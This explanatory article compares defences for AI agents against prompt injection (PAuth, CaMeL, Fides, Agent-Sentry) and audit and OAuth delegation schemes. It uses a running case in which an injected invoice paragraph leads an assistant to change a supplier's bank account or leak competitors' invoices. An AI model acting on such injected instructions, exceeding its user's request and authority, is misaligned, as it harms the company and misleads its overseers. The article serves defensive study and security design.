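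Attackers could also exploit the way requests are rewritten, though this is less obvious. If a request refers to a file, a PAuth assistant may read the file first and submit a new version of the request with the value filled in and highlighted. An assistant misled by an injection would fill in the attacker's value, and only Dana's review would stop it. Sharma and colleagues assume that users carefully review every request, which is optimistic given how people treat approval prompts.

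Hagverdiyev's paired-replay study submitted identical saved requests under broad and narrow authorization. The researcher wrote the permissions by hand, so the study did not test how to determine which permissions a task needs. Across the five models, 2,054 of 6,374 valid decisions (32%) fell outside the task's authority. The narrow token prevented all the harm, but 405 of these requests failed even with the broad token, so narrowing the permissions made no difference to them.

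After a call was rejected, Hagverdiyev gave the model another turn and counted it as continuing safely if it made a permitted call or no call at all. The rate of safe continuation ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B with the narrow token to 100% for Qwen3 4B. He didn't check whether the user got a correct answer. In the small AgentDojo test, narrowing the token made little difference to task completion under attack, with 6 of 24 tasks completed compared with 5 of 24 under the broad token. The models were so weak that they completed only 9 of 24 tasks without any attack.

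### Following the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label on each count:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
- readable by {Dana, Halden} + readable by {Dana, Brook Street} = readable by {Dana}

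A simple version of this stops Tuesday's attack. The host labels Dana's request as trusted and the text of every invoice as untrusted. Once the model has read an invoice, its whole context and every call it writes afterwards are untrusted. A rule that changes to bank details require trusted data would then block the call. But the same rule would block Monday's legitimate update if Dana had looked at any invoices earlier in the conversation.

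CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, and Fides, from Microsoft, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both to Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and a separate one reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes the original in these steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as restricted Python code.
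2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. Where the plan needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it.
4. The interpreter stores each value with tags that record its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Dana's two requests might produce these plans:

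```python
# Monday: "Set supplier 5120's bank account to 0007714420"
update_supplier(supplier_id="5120", bank_account="0007714420")

# Tuesday: "Summarise this week's invoices"
texts = []
for item in list_invoices("2026-10-05", "2026-10-06"):
    texts.append(get_invoice(item.id))
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these invoices", texts)
```

The attacker's paragraph reaches the quarantined model on Tuesday and may well fool it. The model can then write a misleading summary, but it can't add a step to the plan, which contains no update step.

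*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, whose planner works step by step like an ordinary assistant and doesn't need a complete plan at the start. The software hides only the tool results that would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. The planner receives a variable name such as `#get_invoice_0` in place of Brook Street's invoice. It can pass the variable to another tool or query an isolated model about its contents. It can also open the variable, but its context then takes on the label of the contents.

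Fides also limits how much an isolated model can send back. If the planner accepts only a yes or no on whether an invoice includes a fuel surcharge, the attacker controls at most one bit. A policy may treat an answer this small as safe. That is reasonable for the surcharge question, but it would be a poor rule for "Should we pay this invoice?", because that one bit determines whether the invoice is paid.

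Before a consequential call, Fides can require both the decision to make the call and all its arguments to be trusted. Both halves of the rule are necessary, as four versions of the bank change show:

| Dana's request | Source of the decision to update | Source of the account number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Set supplier 5120's bank account to 0007714420" | Dana | Dana | Allow |
| "Summarise this week's invoices" | Invoice | Invoice | Deny |
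| "Is 0005559034 really Halden's account?" | Invoice | Dana | Deny |
| "Use the account on the courier's invoice" | Dana | Invoice | Deny |

In the third row, Dana typed the attacker's number because she is suspicious of it. A check that tested only whether her request contained the number would accept the update.

Costa and colleagues relax the rule for some arguments. When an assistant sends a message, the recipient must come from trusted data, but the text may draw on untrusted content, because otherwise no assistant could email a summary of a web page. This exception would also allow the false message about Halden's bank, so the company would still need a stricter rule for email to colleagues who can edit supplier records.

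With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including Fides, so hiding data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1. With them off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle hidden variables better.

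Its guarantee covers direct flows of data, but an outsider who can see which tools an assistant calls might still infer something from the sequence. Costa and colleagues accept this risk because preventing it would mean barring the assistant from most outward actions once it had read anything secret.

The main difficulty is with tasks whose steps depend on a document's contents. A planner can fix the steps for summarising invoices without reading any of them. But if Dana asks the assistant to complete everything due today on a to-do list, it has to read the list to know which tools to use. If outsiders can add items to the list, a strict policy will stop the assistant from acting on it.

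### Comparing a call with past behaviour

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-written policies and plans fixed in advance are too rigid, and that a defence should instead learn what an assistant normally does. For each run, their system, Agent-Sentry, builds a graph showing which earlier result supplied each tool-call argument.

A classifier trained on past runs scores each call using 17 features, including the preceding calls and the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. It allows calls that score below 0.33 and blocks those at 0.66 or above. For the rest, the system checks the argument values against a list of known values. If a value is neither on the list nor traceable to a trusted source, a language model makes the final decision after reading the request, the call and short excerpts from the untrusted documents.

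On a set of 5,380 recorded runs that the researchers created, this combination blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. The language model judged only 3.1% of actions. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a second test environment with more open-ended tasks, the results were weaker. The researchers also tested CaMeL there, along with Progent, which restricts tools through a policy language:

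| System | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked | Seconds per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-Sentry, learned classifier, new runs | 69.1% | 91.2% | 4.3 |
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules, new runs | 87.1% | 93.2% | 5.5 |
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules, runs it was built from | 95.1% | 94.3% | 5.5 |
| Progent | 93.7% | 88.4% | 4.3 |
| CaMeL | 31.0% | 99.3% | 26.6 |

The headline figures in Agent-Sentry's abstract match the third row, where the researchers tested the rules on the same runs they used to write them. They justify this by noting that the policies for Progent and CaMeL also drew on the full test environments. The second row is a better guide to how Agent-Sentry handles requests it hasn't seen before, and there it loses about one legitimate run in eight.

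By contrast, CaMeL is almost perfectly secure but completes only 31% of tasks. That figure comes from a competitor's test, which includes tasks that are particularly hard to plan in advance, so it probably understates how well CaMeL would handle invoice summaries. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) is more favourable but still criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because Python's dynamic types and exceptions make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

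Agent-Sentry also depends on the model for its evidence. The software adds two fields to each tool's schema, in which the model must state where each argument came from and whether it copied, derived or made up the value. An injected paragraph could tell the model to name Dana's request as the source. CaMeL and Fides don't have this weakness, because ordinary software applies their labels and the model can't change them.

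Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge the problem and check the model's statements against the text. If the model attributes `0005559034` to Dana, the software finds that her request doesn't contain the number and that an invoice does. These checks work well for a copied number but less well if the invoice spells out the digits in words, because the number then doesn't appear in the text. The call may still look suspicious for other reasons, but the researchers say only that the checks make them less dependent on the model's statements.

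Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of attacks across three wordings, which suggests that it doesn't rely on particular phrases. But the attacks were all recordings, and nobody rewrote them after seeing what Agent-Sentry blocked. Such rewriting has defeated other defences.

### When the account number has to come from the invoice

Dana might reasonably write, "Update Brook Street's bank account to the one on its latest invoice." She has asked for the change, and the number must come from a document that an outsider wrote. The invoice may be genuine, or the attacker in Brook Street's mailbox may have replaced the number. Each design treats both versions the same way:

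| Design | Result for a genuine or a forged number |
| --- | --- |
| PAuth, number in the invoice's free text | Asks Dana to confirm the number |
| PAuth, number in a separate field of the record | Allows the call |
| Task-to-scope matching | Allows the call |
| CaMeL or Fides, strict policy | Denies the call |
| CaMeL or Fides, policy with an exception for invoices | Allows the call |
| Agent-Sentry | May allow the call |

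PAuth's two results follow from how it treats sources. If a model has to find the number in free text, the slice contains a placeholder that no value can match, so the server prompts the user. If `get_invoice` returned the bank details in a separate field, the slice could refer to that field directly, and the accounting system would sign whatever it contained. The signature proves that the number came from the accounting system's copy of the invoice, but not that it belongs to Brook Street.

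Sequeira and colleagues' final judge checks for values that come from commands in a document rather than from its ordinary content. They say it won't reliably stop a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

Tracking can't fix this, because the two invoices differ only in whether the account is really Brook Street's. Somebody has to phone the courier to find out. The most useful check would detect that the account number came from an outsider and hold the tool call until somebody has confirmed it. PAuth, CaMeL and Fides could all support such a rule, but task-to-scope matching can't, since it does not examine the number.

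The burden these systems impose depends heavily on how often people make such requests, and the evidence on that is poor. Of PAuth's 100 original tasks, 29 left out a value or referred to another document for it. Sequeira and colleagues consider AgentDojo unrealistic because its users rely on untrusted documents for every sensitive value, and their own dataset includes requests that state some of those values. Both systems score best on requests that their designers wrote or rewrote to contain more detail. Neither paper measures how clerks like Dana phrase their requests.

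### Permitted calls that add up

Checking each call separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of calls. Suppose Brook Street, a courier, emails a question about its September invoices, and Dana asks the assistant to reply. The task requires permission to read invoices and email Brook Street. The courier's email also contains an injected request for other couriers' recent invoices "for comparison". The assistant reads 40 of them and includes their prices in the reply. Both operations are permitted, but together they disclose competitors' prices to Brook Street.

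Surapani and colleagues describe limiting this accumulation as one of the field's two main unsolved problems. The designs above solve parts of it.

Limiting the token to the tools the task needs doesn't help, because the attack uses the same tools. Limiting it to Brook Street's own invoices would help if someone derived that limit correctly. PAuth would derive it correctly if its slice named the courier. It would also prompt Dana about the reply, because the server can't predict its text.

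Confidentiality labels suit this case best. If only the company and the other courier may read that courier's invoice, then only the company may read the combined reply, and the policy blocks sending it to Brook Street. This holds whether the assistant read one invoice or 40. However, the method depends on the company labeling its documents correctly, which many companies don't do.

*Bounded Agents* takes another approach and bans combinations of actions. It defines a scope as

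S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that may not occur together. When one agent delegates to another, the new scope keeps only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and every ban from either:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Delegation can therefore never remove a ban. But a ban on "read an invoice, then send mail outside the company" would stop Dana's legitimate reply as well. The company would need someone to define more specific types of action, such as "read another supplier's invoice".

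Money adds up without any mixing of data, so labels don't help there. A rule that the assistant may make payments of up to $500 permits twenty payments of $490, or $9,800 in total. The obvious answer is a budget for the whole task:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B

The software must then keep a running total, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes such shared limits as part of deciding whether delegated authority is still valid. Exact checks on each value also need a way to track earlier calls. PAuth accepts a call that matches any slice for the current task, but the matching doesn't count calls, so the accounting system would still need its own protection against running a correct payment twice.

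Spreading harm over many tasks can get around a cumulative limit that resets with each task, while a limit that never resets will eventually block ordinary work. Costa and colleagues say that Fides could easily be extended to check the whole sequence of calls. The programming does seem easy, but deciding which sequences to forbid is harder and requires the company to know what each task was supposed to achieve.

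### Where the designers disagree

The proposals differ most in which software they trust. CaMeL and Fides run in the host, and their guarantees hold only if the host is not compromised and every call passes through it. Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker may fully control the assistant, so they move the check to the servers. This reduces privacy, because every connected server receives the full text of the request. If Dana asked the assistant to summarise invoices and then draft a note about her sick leave, the accounting vendor would also see the part about her sick leave.

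Sharma and colleagues also class CaMeL and Fides as access control, meaning general rules that someone writes before any task exists. They point out that a $500 limit doesn't entitle an assistant to pay $499 when the user said $100. This criticism is fair to the policies in both systems, but it gives too little credit to CaMeL's plan, which comes from the user's request and would contain the $100. However, the accounting system doesn't receive that plan, so it can't check whether the host followed it. Sharma and colleagues regard the approaches as compatible, and a company could run Fides in the host and PAuth at the server.

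Costa and colleagues, who designed Fides, argue that a defence that works most of the time gives too little assurance in fields such as banking. Sequeira and colleagues, who designed Agent-Sentry, reply that strict systems refuse too much legitimate work. Agent-Sentry's rules let through about 7% of attacks on new runs, which might be acceptable for calendar entries. Supplier bank accounts are a better case for a strict system, because Dana's company changes them only a handful of times a year and denying a few genuine changes would do little harm.

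## Why application audit logs lose the cause of an action

Suppose Dana's company had none of these defences on Friday 2 October, so the injected update to Halden's record went through. On 16 October the company pays $4,200 into the attacker's account. Halden phones on 20 November to ask about its overdue invoice, and an auditor looks up supplier 4471 in the accounting system's audit log. One entry covers the change of bank account:

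```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-02T09:14:07Z",
  "user": "dana-2087",
  "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
  "source_ip": "203.0.113.24",
  "operation": "update_supplier",
  "object": "supplier 4471",
  "new_bank_account": "0005559034",
  "result": "success"
}
```

The accounting system took `user` and `client_id` from the access token, `source_ip` from the network connection and the other details from the call. The assistant's provider runs the host on its own servers, so `source_ip` is the provider's address. Every field is accurate, but the auditor can't tell from them why the account changed.

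### Three histories with the same entry

The injected run is only one way to produce this entry. Here are three:

| History | What happened before the call | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The attacker emailed Dana a forged letter from Halden's mailbox. She believed it and told the assistant to change the account. | Make sure Dana phones suppliers before changing their bank details |
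| Injection | Dana asked for a summary, and the model followed the hidden paragraph in Halden's invoice. | Restrict the assistant and check the other documents it has read |
| Theft | A thief broke into the provider's servers, copied Dana's token and sent the update from there without using a model. | Revoke the token and find out what else the thief took |

Let L(*h*) be the log entry that history *h* produces, and let *f* be any method of working out the cause from that entry. It could be an auditor's judgement, a set of rules or a machine-learning model. Then:

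if L(*h*₁) = L(*h*₂), then *f*(L(*h*₁)) = *f*(L(*h*₂))

The method gives the same answer for both histories, so if their causes differ, the answer is wrong for at least one. A more sophisticated method has the same problem because its input is also the same for both histories.

The auditor can still guess. If the request and the injection are both certain to produce this entry, Bayes' rule gives:

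P(injection | entry) ÷ P(request | entry) = P(injection) ÷ P(request)

Reading the entry doesn't change the odds that Dana asked for the change. Clerks probably ask for bank changes more often than invoices contain successful injections, so a request from Dana may be the likelier explanation. But an auditor who always assumes this will never find an injection and will sometimes blame Dana for a change she didn't request. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to contest what an agent did with their authority, but this entry gives Dana no evidence to support her side.

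The argument applies only to the records the auditor has, and further records can sometimes distinguish the histories. In the injected run, the update follows four invoice reads within a minute or so, whereas a plain request to change the account might produce the update alone. That pattern is useful evidence, but Dana could also have asked for the summary, opened the forged letter and requested the change in the same conversation, which would leave the same five entries in the accounting system. Only Dana's instruction always differs between the request and the injection, and the accounting system never received it.

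### Fields that can reveal a thief

The `source_ip` field is often the best clue to a stolen token, because a thief usually works from somewhere else. Use of the same token from two distant addresses within minutes would be a strong sign of theft. An unfamiliar address is weaker evidence when an assistant is involved. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* points out that the person who starts a task and the agent that carries it out may not share an address, a device or even a system.

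The client identifier doesn't show whether the host or a thief used the token, because it is part of the token and identifies the host in both cases. The identifier would differ if the thief had instead stolen Dana's password and signed in through another program.

A log can also include a hash of the token, which identifies the token without revealing it. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced these hashes, along with a field for the type of credential, so that an organisation could search for everything done with a particular token. Once somebody suspects that a token has been stolen, this search shows the extent of the theft.

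None of these fields distinguishes a call the user requested from one caused by an injection. In both cases, the same host sends the same call with the same token from the same address. CrowdStrike's *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments* points out that OAuth also has no standard field for the particular session or task. With a session field, the auditor would at least know which conversation to look for.

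The theft of tokens from Drift in 2025 is a real case of the third history. Hundreds of companies had connected Drift, a sales product that Salesloft had acquired, to their Salesforce accounts through OAuth. An attacker obtained valid refresh tokens and used them to enter the Salesforce accounts of more than 700 organisations, according to an article that Material Security contributed to The Hacker News. The attacker then exported data in bulk and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys.

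Multi-factor authentication didn't help, because the attacker didn't sign in but presented tokens for an integration that the customers had already approved. The article calls earlier phishing the likely source of the tokens but offers no evidence for this. Material Security, which sells OAuth monitoring, recommends watching what each connected application does over time. That is sensible advice for bulk exports, which look different from a sales tool's normal work, but a single change to a supplier record would be much harder to spot. The company's research found that 45% of organisations do nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale.

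### Where the cause drops out

The auditor could try to follow the call back from the accounting system to Dana. Information is missing at several points along the way.

Dana's request and the rest of the model's context stay with the host, so the cause of the call never reaches the accounting system.

A tool server may also replace the user's identity. If Dana's company had written its own tool server, the server might have connected to the accounting system through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The log would then list something like `invoice-tools` as the user and omit both Dana and the assistant. In a survey reported in Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), 43% of organisations said they relied on shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said that agents sometimes operate under a human user's identity, as Dana's does.

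The log entry also lacks the policy decision. The value `success` means that the accounting system changed the record. The auditor can't tell from it whether a gateway checked the call, which rule allowed it, or whether Dana approved it, and can't see that she had switched off the approval prompts. If the host or a gateway recorded any of this, it did so in a different log. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the same problem with payments, where a typical log records that a payment ran but doesn't clearly link it to what the user wanted or approved.

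Even if every log exists, they share no identifier that links their entries. The call's `id` was 5, but that number only matches a response to its request, and the next conversation may have a call number 5 as well. The auditor therefore has to compare timestamps, which may work for an assistant that made one call that morning but becomes unreliable when the systems' clocks differ or one user has several conversations open. Auth0 recommends giving each agent run a single identifier and recording it in every log, which would remove the guesswork.

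The logs also expire at different times. Dana's accounting system keeps entries for seven years, so the entry with her name on it lasts until 2033. The assistant's provider deletes conversations after 30 days, so the conversation from 2 October is deleted on 1 November, nearly three weeks before Halden phones.

### What Microsoft 365 records

Large vendors now record more than Dana's accounting system does. Microsoft 365 has three logs that an investigator might use for an assistant's action:

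| Log | What it records | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot interaction record in Purview, Microsoft's compliance service | User, time, application, agent, model, and the files or emails that Copilot accessed | The text of the prompt and response |
| Graph activity log | Application, user, scopes, network address, and the method and web address of each request | The body of the request, the prompt and any document the model read |
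| Sign-in log in Entra, Microsoft's identity service | User, application, token identifier and whether the identity belongs to an agent | What the application later did with the token |

The Copilot record comes closest to capturing a cause. Microsoft's documentation lists a field, `XPIADetected`, which records whether the system detected an injection in each resource. XPIA stands for "cross prompt injection attack", Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection. If Halden's invoice had been a file in Microsoft 365, a value of true would have shown the auditor which file to inspect. But it would not prove that the model followed the injected instruction, and a value of false could mean that the detector missed the injection.

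The record identifies each prompt and response by number but doesn't contain their text. That text is in the user's mailbox, according to Microsoft's guide to Agent 365, its service for managing agents. An investigator with the right permissions can search for it there unless the organisation's separate retention policy has deleted it. The guide also describes the audit log as capturing prompts and responses, which could lead a reader to expect the full text in the log.

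Microsoft's standard auditing includes these records for its own assistants. For other companies' AI applications, a customer has to enable pay-as-you-go billing, and Microsoft keeps the records for 180 days.

Microsoft Graph is the interface that programs use to reach mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365. Its activity log can cover requests from any connected application, including an outside assistant, but an administrator has to turn it on and pay to store it. The columns that Microsoft lists would show that an assistant sent an email as Dana, but not what led to it.

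Graeber, in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, tested how well these logs fit together. In May 2026 he staged an incident in which an agent sent an email from his account to an outside address, with the subject "Here is your invoice". He then followed it through the logs:

1. The Purview record named both the agent and Graeber, and included the recipient, the subject and an identifier for the token. Its network address belonged to Microsoft.
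2. The token identifier and a request identifier led to the matching entry in the Graph log. This contained a different network address, which Graeber took to be the true one.
3. The token identifier also led to the sign-in record, which contained the agent's name, Agent001, and its scopes, including permission to send mail.

Microsoft has therefore partly solved the problem of joining logs, at least among its own services. The first step also shows the risk of relying on a network address to detect a thief, because an investigator who stopped there would have had the wrong address.

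Some of the fields that mark agents are hard to interpret. The sign-in record had `agentType` set to `agenticAppInstance`, meaning that an agent was involved, and `agentSubjectType` set to `notAgentic`, meaning that it acted for a human. Graeber had to combine the two to infer that the agent was using a person's authority, because no single field records this. Microsoft has also added `agentType` to Entra's audit log, with an identifier for the template an administrator used to create the agent.

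All three of Graeber's records also list PowerShell, a scripting tool, as the software that made the request, so he probably sent the email from a script, without a language model. The agent fields were still correct because they describe the identity behind the token. They don't show whether a model chose the action or, if one did, whether a user's request or an injected prompt caused it.

### What GitHub records

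GitHub marks agents more plainly. Three fields in GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* are relevant here:

- `actor_is_agent` is true for every event in this category.
- `agent_session_id` identifies the session that produced the event, if there was one.
- `user` names the person who initiated it, according to GitHub.

An enterprise can also filter its log to show the past 180 days of activity by Copilot, GitHub's own assistant. The session identifier improves on Dana's log because an investigator doesn't have to compare timestamps to find the right conversation. But the log may not contain the conversation itself. Cantina, citing GitHub's documentation, notes that the audit log excludes prompts that a user sends to Copilot locally.

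It is less clear what GitHub logs for outside assistants. Its 2026 list of security log events includes `actor_is_agent` and an identifier for the OAuth application among the fields for ordinary account events. An assistant like Dana's would have no session on GitHub, so its entries would probably identify the application and the token but not the conversation. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, an injection in a public issue led Claude to copy private data into a pull request. GitHub's log could record that pull request's creation and the credential used, but these fields would not identify the issue that caused it.

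### When Copilot read a file without an entry

Records of what an assistant read are useful only if they are complete. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording that it had opened the file. He describes the test in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. The log included the file when he asked for an ordinary summary, but not when he also asked Copilot not to link to the file.

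Korman noticed the missing entries by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, so he believes the gap also occurred by accident in other organisations. Michael Bargury of Zenity, another security company, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

According to Korman, Microsoft fixed the fault in August and rated it "important", but didn't assign it a public vulnerability number and had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports an independent test of the fix with a similar prompt, in which the audit record included the files Copilot had consulted. This suggests that the fix works, though it can't restore entries missing from before August.

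Korman was mainly worried about dishonest employees who might use Copilot to read files without leaving a trace. The gap could also have hidden a prompt injection. If the file missing from the log contained the attacker's instruction, an investigator would have had no reason to open it. Korman's tests used requests typed by a user, so it is unclear whether an instruction inside a document could also have suppressed the log entry.

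### The 28% figure

Strata, which sells identity software, claims that only 28% of organisations can reliably trace an agent's actions to a human sponsor across all environments. The figure comes from a survey that Strata paid the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, to run. Strata also helped write the questions. The Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

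The original wording was "to a human or system", so some of the 28% may be able to trace an action only as far as another program. The share who can name a responsible person could be smaller than Strata's version suggests. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

| Can the organisation reliably trace agent actions to a human or system? | Share |
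| --- | --- |
| Yes, in all environments | 28% |
| Only in some environments | 46% |
| No | 9% |
| Unsure | 16% |

So 74% claimed they could do it somewhere, which is much less alarming. Nobody checked these answers against logs. In the same survey, 45% said they had end-to-end session tracing, which suggests that some of them don't have it in every environment.

A separate Alliance survey, the one with the figures on shared accounts, had a similar result. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations can't clearly tell agent activity from human activity. According to Security Point Break, these respondents said they could not do so "very clearly", so some of them may manage it fairly well. Aembit, which commissioned this survey, also sells identity software.

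Both surveys ask about identity, which wouldn't show what caused the update in Dana's case. Her company can trace the update to a human because her name is in the log entry, but her name would be there whether she requested the update, an invoice caused it or a thief sent it.

### Who should keep the missing part

The accounting vendor can reasonably reply that application logs exist to record access and changes, and have never included motives. When a clerk changes a bank account in her browser, the log doesn't include her reason either, so the auditor asks her.

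That worked because the person named in the log had chosen the action and could usually explain it. Dana can't explain an update she didn't know about. She can only say that she asked for a summary, which the log appears to contradict. Asking the model in November wouldn't help either, because the conversation has been deleted and the model could only guess at a plausible explanation. Somebody therefore has to record the cause when the call happens.

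But the vendor shouldn't necessarily do this, because it would need every prompt and document, which raises the same privacy problem as PAuth. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* gives two reasons for keeping prompts out of general audit logs: administrators could read employees' private conversations, and an attacker who took over an administrator's account could collect them all. Fuller records can also create legal risks. Office 365 IT Pros cites the law firm Redgrave's concern that records of the files Copilot opened could bring those files into a lawsuit, even if Copilot accessed them only briefly.

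The host is the natural place to record the missing part, because it already has Dana's request, the invoices and the model's output. Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose a similar division, in which the user's software would record prompts and approvals, the agent its decisions and calls, and the service the results. Their proposal is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official status.

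They also want the records stored separately from the agent, since an agent's account of its own actions won't convince an outsider. For Dana's company, the same concern applies to the provider. If the assistant followed an attacker's instruction, the provider might share the blame for the loss, and it would also control the best evidence.

Before connecting the assistant to the accounting system, the company should therefore find out what the host records, how long the provider keeps those records and whether the company can export a copy. If the company had exported them and kept the copy for as long as the accounting log, it would still have had Dana's request and Halden's invoice when it needed them on 20 November.

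## Tokens that name the agent as well as the user

The log entry for Halden's new bank account contains Dana's user identifier and the host's `client_id`, but nothing that identifies her particular assistant. The provider's product has the same `client_id` for every company that uses it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues; RFC 8693), a published standard, defines a way to identify a second party in a token. Several newer proposals adapt it to AI agents.

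### Impersonation and delegation

Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for a program to use a person's authority. In impersonation, the program receives the person's rights within some defined context, and anyone who receives the token in that context cannot distinguish the program from the person. In delegation, the program (the actor) keeps its own identity, and the recipient knows that it is acting for the person (the subject).

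Impersonation and delegation tokens differ in what the recipient can see, and either kind can be broad or narrow. An impersonation token might be limited to one scope, a few minutes or a single use.

Dana's plain token has her identifier in `sub` and no claim for an actor, so a server that reads only `sub` will treat the assistant as Dana. A server that also reads `client_id` can infer that an assistant is involved. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, calls this implicit delegation and notes that many deployments rely on it.

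### How a token exchange works

Suppose the accounting vendor adopts token exchange. The host now holds two tokens that work only at the vendor's sign-in service. One is the subject token, which represents Dana. Without its times, it decodes to:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://signin.accounting.example",
  "aud": "https://signin.accounting.example",
  "sub": "dana-2087",
  "scope": "invoices.read suppliers.write",
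  "may_act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/31" }
}
```

The other is the actor token, whose `sub` is `https://assistant.example/agents/31`. This address identifies the assistant that Dana's company uses, as distinct from the provider's other assistants. The exchange then works as follows:

1. The host sends both tokens to the sign-in service and names the accounting system as the server it wants to call.
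2. The service validates both tokens. The optional `may_act` claim tells it that agent 31 may act for Dana. Without that claim, it would have to rely on its own policy.
3. The service issues a new access token. It copies Dana's identifier into `sub` and the assistant's into a new claim, `act`.
4. The host sends the new token with its calls to the accounting system.

| Claim | Plain token | Token from the exchange |
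| --- | --- | --- |
| `iss` | `https://signin.accounting.example` | Same |
| `sub` | `dana-2087` | Same |
| `aud` | `https://mcp.accounting.example/mcp` | Same |
| `client_id` | `https://assistant.example/client.json` | Same |
| `scope` | `invoices.read suppliers.write` | Same |
| `act` | Absent | `{"sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/31"}` |

A host that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token. Even if it sends one, it may not get a delegation token, because Jones and colleagues let the authorization server decide whether to name both parties in the new token. The exchange leaves the original tokens valid unless they were single-use. If Dana's subject token had worked at the accounting system, the host could have kept using it there without leaving a record of the actor.

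### When a second agent joins

Dana's company adds a second agent, from a different provider, to maintain supplier records. The invoice assistant calls this records agent with a token meant for it. The records agent exchanges that token, together with its own actor token, for one that the accounting system accepts. The main claims are now:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana-2087",
  "aud": "https://mcp.accounting.example/mcp",
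  "scope": "suppliers.write",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://records.example/agents/8",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example/agents/31"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor, here the records agent. Earlier actors sit inside it, with the earliest one deepest.

Under Jones and colleagues' rules, the accounting system may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow access. The token lists earlier actors only for information. This keeps decisions simple, but it could undermine the company's ban on bank changes by the invoice assistant. If the records agent's role permits such changes, an injection could lead the invoice assistant to ask the records agent for one. The accounting system would accept the update because it would check only Dana and the records agent, and both have permission.

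The authorization server can prevent this during the exchange. The invoice assistant is still the current actor in the token that the records agent presents, so the server can apply the assistant's limits and issue a token without `suppliers.write`. The standard permits a narrower token but doesn't require one, so the company would have to ask the vendor what its server does.

### What the newer proposals add

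The newer proposals began as Internet-Drafts by individuals. An Internet-Draft is a working document that expires after at most six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

RFC 8693 doesn't cover the consent screen. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed adding a `requested_actor` parameter to the request that opens the consent screen, so that the user consents to a specific agent. The host would then authenticate that agent with an actor token when exchanging the one-time code. With this extension, Dana would have approved agent 31 in August instead of the provider's whole product. The draft has expired, and according to a March 2026 version of McGuinness's profile, the basic sign-in flow still has no general parameter for an actor other than the client.

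McGuinness's profile of `act` requires each actor to have an `iss` value as well as `sub`, because two companies might both have an "agent 31". A recommended `sub_profile` classifies the actor, for example as `ai_agent` or `service`, using a vocabulary from *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026). If the classification is missing, a server with different rules for different types must treat the actor as unclassified and should apply the stricter policy. An authorization server can't drop earlier actors to shorten a chain, and must reject a request that would exceed its maximum chain length.

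*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) covers calls inside one organisation. A transaction token is a short-lived, signed token that the organisation's services pass to each other in place of the original access token. Raut adds a claim called `agentic_ctx`, which records how many agents have handled the request, which one started and which one is acting now. The organisation's token service issues a replacement with updated values whenever a new agent takes over.

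Raut and McGuinness use `act` differently. In McGuinness's profile, the outermost `act` identifies the records agent once that agent takes over, as in the nested token above. In Raut's design, `act` still identifies the agent that obtained the original access token, and the records agent appears only in `agentic_ctx`. A server written for one design could therefore apply its policy to the wrong agent if it received a token from the other.

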